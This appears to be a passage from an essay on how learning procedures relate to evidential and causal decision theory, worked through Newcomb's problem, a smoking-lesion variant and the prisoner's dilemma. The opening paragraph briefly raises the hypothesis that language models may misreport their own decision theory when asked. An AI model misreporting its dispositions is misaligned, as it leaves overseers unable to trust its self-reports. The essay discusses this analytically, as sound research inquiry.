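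The opinions of existing models also seem to count against Mallen's conclusion. On DTBench, more capable models have tended to be less sympathetic to CDT. Experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their preferred theory 100 times each, and both named functional decision theory every time. One commenter suggested that either current training doesn't encourage CDT behaviour, or the effect found in Kimi doesn't hold for these models and they are learning to misreport their decision theory. A contributor to DTBench favoured the first explanation, arguing that AI companies haven't yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Testing what models do in multi-agent situations would be more informative than asking which theory they endorse.

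Developers may also choose rewards that remove the incentive to defect. If every copy receives the team's total, cooperating in the dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 adds 1 to the reward whatever the other copy does. An agent that follows CDT and wants a high team total therefore cooperates too, so the reward doesn't favour either theory. One commenter expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to train models that coordinate well, and thought this training would push the models away from CDT by the same mechanism that pushed Kimi towards it. But any change in a model's opinions would again depend on which arguments it already associates with cooperation.

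## Learning the value of whole policies

A policy gradient doesn't account for the environment's response to the policy because it compares actions while the policy stays fixed. A learner that scores whole policies includes that response without any extra term. It follows one policy for a while, records the average reward, tries another, and keeps the best. In Newcomb's problem with 10 and 5 in the boxes, policies that one-box with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 earn averages of 5, 7.5 and 10, so this learner ends up one-boxing. It is less clear whether that makes it an evidential decision theorist.

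### Doing what has worked well

The "law of effect", which goes back to Edward Thorndike's work on animal learning in the 1890s, is roughly that an animal repeats behavior that has been rewarded before. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, applies it to Newcomb-like problems. An agent faces a series of similarly structured problems, and in each one it does whatever has been followed by high rewards in the past. He claims that this procedure results in EDT and calls the result trivial to prove.

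Suppose the agent takes some option x in many rounds and sees the utility that follows each time. If these utilities are independent draws from one distribution, their average approaches E[U | x] by the law of large numbers. An agent that takes the option with the highest average then takes the one with the highest conditional expected utility, as EDT prescribes.

The argument works only if the agent keeps trying every option and finds out what it received. The chance that the box is full after a given choice must also be the same in every round, and a choice in one round must not change what is in later boxes. The argument assumes nothing about why options and payoffs are correlated. Oesterheld's motive for the exercise is that counterfactuals are untestable, since nobody can observe what a one-boxer would have received by taking both boxes. Although this may make decision theories look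 untestable too, anyone can run a learning procedure and see what it does.

The proof leaves open what x is. If the predictor foresees each action with a fixed accuracy, x can be an action, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff when the accuracy is high enough. If the predictor responds to the policy, one-boxing earns 9 on average in a round played at p = 0.9 but only 1 in a round played at p = 0.1, so rounds with different policies are not alike when x is an action. Taking x to be the policy avoids this problem, because p = 0.9 earns 9.5 on average whenever the agent follows it.

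### Randomised choices

*The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the subject for agents that randomise. To see why randomising matters in the running example, suppose a learner spends 1,000 rounds on each of three policies against a predictor who responds to p.

| Policy | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
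|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | never taken | 5 | 5 |
| p = 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| p = 1 | 10 | never taken | 10 |
| All 3,000 rounds | 8.33 | 6.67 | 7.5 |

A learner that scores policies compares the values in the last column and chooses p = 1. A learner that scores actions under a single policy can compare them only at p = 0.5, where two-boxing is better by 5. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied make this second comparison, so they can't settle on one-boxing. Both kinds of learner repeat what has worked well, so Oesterheld's result doesn't conflict with that of Bell and colleagues. The bottom row favours one-boxing only because it pools several policies, as the earlier record of 1,000 episodes did.

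The learner that scores policies faces an ordinary bandit problem in which each arm is a policy. Its average reward for each policy converges if it never stops trying any of them, and it can settle on always one-boxing even though that policy isn't ratifiable.

However, the same difficulty can arise when the learner chooses between policies. Suppose that each morning the learner picks "always one-box" with probability x and "always two-box" otherwise, and that the predictor knows x but not the day's pick. The box is then full with probability x. The one-boxing policy earns 10x on average and the two-boxing policy earns 10x + 5, so the learner will come to prefer two-boxing. Scoring policies helps only when the predictor responds to the policy the learner has picked, not just to how the learner picks.

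### Selection between types

Evolution can also select between policies without any individual learning. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) describe two populations, predictors and predictees, whose members are paired at random. A predictor forecasts a predictee's choice by observing its type. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utilities (the Backtracking Principle), and it one-boxes. The other type ignores its predictability (the Disconnection Principle) and two-boxes. They find that evolution favours the backtrackers.

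If the boxes contain 10 and 5 and observation is perfect, backtrackers receive 10 and the others receive 5. If each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff, the ratio of backtrackers to the others doubles every generation, so backtrackers who start as 1% of the population become a majority after seven generations.

This depends on how well predictors can identify types. If they identify a type correctly with probability α, the payoffs are the same as with a predictor who foresees actions with that accuracy, so selection favours backtrackers only when α is above 0.75. If types are invisible, two-boxers get 5 more in every generation and take over. The model also has only two types. A third type that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would receive 15, and it would spread until predictors learned to distinguish it from backtrackers.

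Albert and Heiner add an explicit causal analysis to show that their result doesn't depend on unusual causal assumptions. An agent's type exists before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the choice. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the result, just as she can accept that an agent benefits from developing, before the prediction, a disposition to one-box.

### Evidence from the next action or the whole plan

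One of the two ways to extend EDT to a series of choices evaluates whole policies. Everitt and colleagues define an action-evidential value, which treats only the next action as evidence, and a policy-evidential value, which treats the whole plan as evidence. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e what the agent observes after it, which has utility u(e). The agent's model of the world, μ, includes beliefs about its own future actions. The action-evidential value is

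V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

and the policy-evidential value is

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

with both sums running over e. The extra π stands for the event that all the agent's later actions, up to the end of its life, are the ones its policy prescribes.

The two disagree in a variant of the smoking lesion, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite, and falling ill from it reduces utility by 10. An agent can see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten. Healthy agents always meet one and pet it 20% of the time. Of the infected agents, 80% fall ill before they can meet one. The other 20% meet one and pet it 80% of the time. Petting is worth 1 and does no harm.

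Under either version of EDT, an agent that meets the kitten should leave it alone, because petting would raise its probability of infection to 4/9, while refusing lowers it to 1/21. The question is whether to see the doctor beforehand. Skipping the doctor is not evidence of anything. An agent that considers only that action expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 2/5, so skipping is worth

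2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29

and it pays the doctor's 4. An agent that also counts its later refusal as evidence lowers the 2/5 to 10/31. Skipping is then worth about −3.55, and it stays at home.

Everitt and colleagues' explanation is that the second agent treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. Their formula captures that idea only loosely. In the model, an agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still makes a second choice, which has no consequences and matches the plan half the time. An agent that meets a kitten refuses to pet it 70% of the time. Matching the plan is therefore evidence of having met a kitten. If the meaningless choice matched the plan 70% of the time, the policy-evidential value would also be −4.29. If it always matched, the value would be −5.12. The agent skips the doctor only if this match rate, which has nothing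 to do with cats or parasites, is below about 62%.

The policy value V(π), which a learner measures by trying policies, differs from both of these values. Suppose the learner picks its plan with a private random number, so the parasite does not influence which plan it tries. Then half of its trials of each plan involve the parasite.

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Average when plans are tried at random |
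|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, refuse the kitten | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |
| Skip the doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |

By the last column, the learner sees the doctor. If it couldn't, it would pet the kitten, as a causal decision theorist would.

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT gives the same result whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on all its planned actions. Their intervention sets the actions but not the rule that a predictor reads, so the resulting value also differs from V(π) in Newcomb's problem.

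### Agents that predict their own actions

A running average treats an action as evidence only in the sense that past rewards accompanied it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an idealised agent that deliberately treats its own actions as evidence. They object that the law of effect relies on past rewards. This works in a stationary environment, but other learners keep changing, so an agent among them has to predict what they will do next. Since the others may also be predicting the agent, it should include itself in its model of the world.

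Their agent holds beliefs over "universes". Each universe specifies how the agent will act as well as how everything around it will respond. When the agent acts, it updates on its own action just as it does on an observation:

new weight of a universe = old weight × (probability of the action in that universe) / (overall probability of the action).

It then predicts what follows from the updated weights and plans accordingly. Meulemans and colleagues base this on the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues. One practical reason they give is that current foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions.

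Suppose such an agent plays the dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 against its copy. It considers two universes equally likely. In one, both players cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9. The chance that the copy cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and cooperating is worth 0.64. If the agent defects, the copy cooperates with probability 0.18, and defecting is worth 0.36. The agent therefore cooperates. These values are calculated in the same way as the 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing.

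An agent that predicts its own actions can treat them as evidence about a copy of itself only if it links its beliefs about its policy to its beliefs about the environment. An earlier design called Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so its actions give it no evidence about a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce two equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the actual similarities between the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium, whereas the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that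 their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true universe. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

The gap between the two concepts matters because experience mainly corrects beliefs about actions that the agent takes. Suppose two copies have cooperated for a long time. Each still gives a tiny weight δ to universes in which both now defect, and a tiny weight η to universes in which it defects alone. Its expected payoff given that it defects is 2η/(δ + η). Cooperation is worth 1, so it keeps cooperating if δ is larger than η, and it cannot learn from mutual cooperation whether those relative weights are right. Similarly, for an agent that almost never one-boxes, the value of one-boxing depended on which kind of tremble was more likely.

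Meulemans and colleagues answer with a prior that gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it starts with more weight. This is a reason to expect δ to exceed η for copies, but it doesn't determine how large δ and η are for agents that are only similar. The requirement that the true universe have some weight is also hard to meet, because that universe contains the agent and its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors exist, using oracles and predictors that, much like Taylor's conditional oracles, can answer questions about programs that consult them.

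### Scoring policies without trying them

An agent that knows how its environment responds to policies can calculate V(π) instead of measuring it. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem does this. It lists candidate policies on a grid, calculates a value for each, picks the best and samples an action from it. With 10 and 1 in the boxes, a predictor with accuracy α filled the opaque box with probability (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p, so

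V(p) = 10 × [(1 − α) + (2α − 1)p] + (1 − p)

and each unit of p changes the value by 20α − 11, which explains the agent's threshold of 0.55 for one-boxing. At α = 0.9, always two-boxing earns 2 and always one-boxing earns 9. The agent also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the design handles uncertainty to which the agent can't assign probabilities. The agent considers a set of hypotheses and scores each policy by how well it would do under the least favorable one. For example, if one lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent pulls the second, because its probability of paying is at least 0.4 rather than 0.3. Each hypothesis also has an offset that preserves the value of possibilities that observation has ruled out, so that later choices stay consistent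 with the original plan.

This caution can reduce the agent's reward. In another test, the better of two levers was usually a trap that occasionally paid −1,000. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thought traps were rare had a median regret of 610, meaning that it earned 610 less in expectation than an agent that knew the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs both had a median regret of 9.6. When traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs.

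The agent did not need this caution in Newcomb's problem, where it already knew how the predictor worked. An agent that calculated the ordinary expected value of each policy would have made the same choice.

A learner without such knowledge can instead use the policies it has already tried to estimate how value depends on the policy. In 2020, Jean Harb and colleagues proposed a neural network for this, called a policy evaluation network. It takes a compact description of a policy, based on what the policy does in a set of test states, and predicts the policy's return. The learner can then adjust the policy to raise the predicted return without collecting new data.

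In the running example, a straight line through the averages for p = 0 and p = 0.5 predicts the correct value of 10 for p = 1. But suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is above 0.9. For every policy below that point, the box is empty and the policy earns 5(1 − p). A learner that has tried only those policies would predict 0 for always one-boxing, which would actually earn 10.

### What it costs to compare policies

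As states are added, the number of policies grows much faster than the number of action values. With ten states and two actions in each, a table of action values has 20 entries, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If the probability of choosing the first action in each state can take any of 11 values from 0 to 1, there are about 26 billion policies. An action-value learner can reuse what it learned about one state across many policies, while a learner that only averages each policy's total reward has to start again with every new one. Aryal and colleagues limit their agent to problems with a single state and small sets of hypotheses.

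Comparisons between similar policies are also noisy. In Newcomb's problem, p = 0.9 earns 9.5 on average and p = 1 earns 10. The rewards at p = 0.9 have a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the learner needs about 180 rounds at p = 0.9 to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.25, half the difference between the two policies. Maximisation bias also affects choices between policies, as it does choices between actions. If 1,024 policies were equally good, the one with the highest estimated value would on average appear about 3.2 standard errors better than the rest.

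The environment may also need time to respond. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last 100 rounds in which the learner one-boxed, and the learner has always two-boxed. The learner now tries always one-boxing for some number of rounds, then always two-boxing for the same number.

| Length of each trial | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
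|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 0.95 | 7 |
| 1,000 rounds | 9.5 | 5.5 |

In the short trials, one-boxing earns less because of the learner's old reputation for two-boxing, and two-boxing then earns more because of its new reputation for one-boxing. Only the long trials rank the policies correctly, but they also give everything else more time to change. If other learners adapt over the same 1,000 rounds, a difference between the two averages may come from their adaptation rather than from the policy. Alternating between policies would help separate the two effects, but it requires short trials, which are misleading with this predictor.

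### Does choosing by policy value support EDT?

A learner that one-boxes because 10 is more than 5 has reached the verdict usually associated with EDT, but CDT would choose the same policy before the prediction. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. With the usual million and thousand dollars and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a CDT agent signs if the prediction hasn't yet been made. It then one-boxes and expects $700,000, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. An EDT agent expects $990,000 without the contract and refuses it. The two agents agree about which policy is best, but the CDT agent pays for the contract because it expects that it would otherwise two-box.

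When the agent can see into the box, it is EDT that abandons the policy. In another of their examples, the agent may look before it chooses. Looking and then one-boxing has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But an EDT agent that sees a full box takes both boxes, because it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. It also takes both if it sees an empty box, for the same reason. Because it foresees that it would take both, it avoids looking.

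In the running example, suppose the agent must look in the box before choosing, and the predictor still fills it with probability p, where p is the agent's chance of one-boxing whatever it sees. The policy's value is still 5 + 5p, so a learner that scores these policies will one-box even when it sees a full box, leaving 5 behind. Neither EDT nor CDT would recommend this at that moment. An action-value learner that records what it sees will two-box, since that yields 15 instead of 10 when the box is full and 5 instead of 0 when it is empty.

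People who one-box may also be thinking about policies. Schwarz, whose textbook supplied the formulas for EDT and CDT, reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his recent undergraduate classes accepted EDT. One-boxing alone is therefore weak evidence that a person or program follows EDT.

The parasite example supports the same conclusion. A learner that tries plans at random comes to prefer petting the kitten, although EDT recommends refusing. Everitt and colleagues judge choices by how much utility they get, so they count one-boxing and petting as the winning choices. They conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer, since each loses in one of the two problems. A learner that scores randomly chosen policies wins in both because of a causal difference between the problems. The policy causes the prediction but doesn't cause the parasite.

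Yet the learner draws no such distinction, and its averages stop being causal if something else can predict its choice of policy. Suppose a predictor forecasts which policy the learner will pick, is right 90% of the time, and fills the box before the learner picks. "Always one-box" then averages 9 and "always two-box" averages 6. The learner picks "always one-box", although its pick can no longer affect the box and CDT would now advise picking "always two-box". Oesterheld's result applies to policies just as it did to actions, so each policy's average converges to the expected utility conditional on choosing that policy. This conditional value agrees with CDT's advice about policies when the learner's pick is correlated with things outside the learner only through the pick's effects. Otherwise the two can differ.
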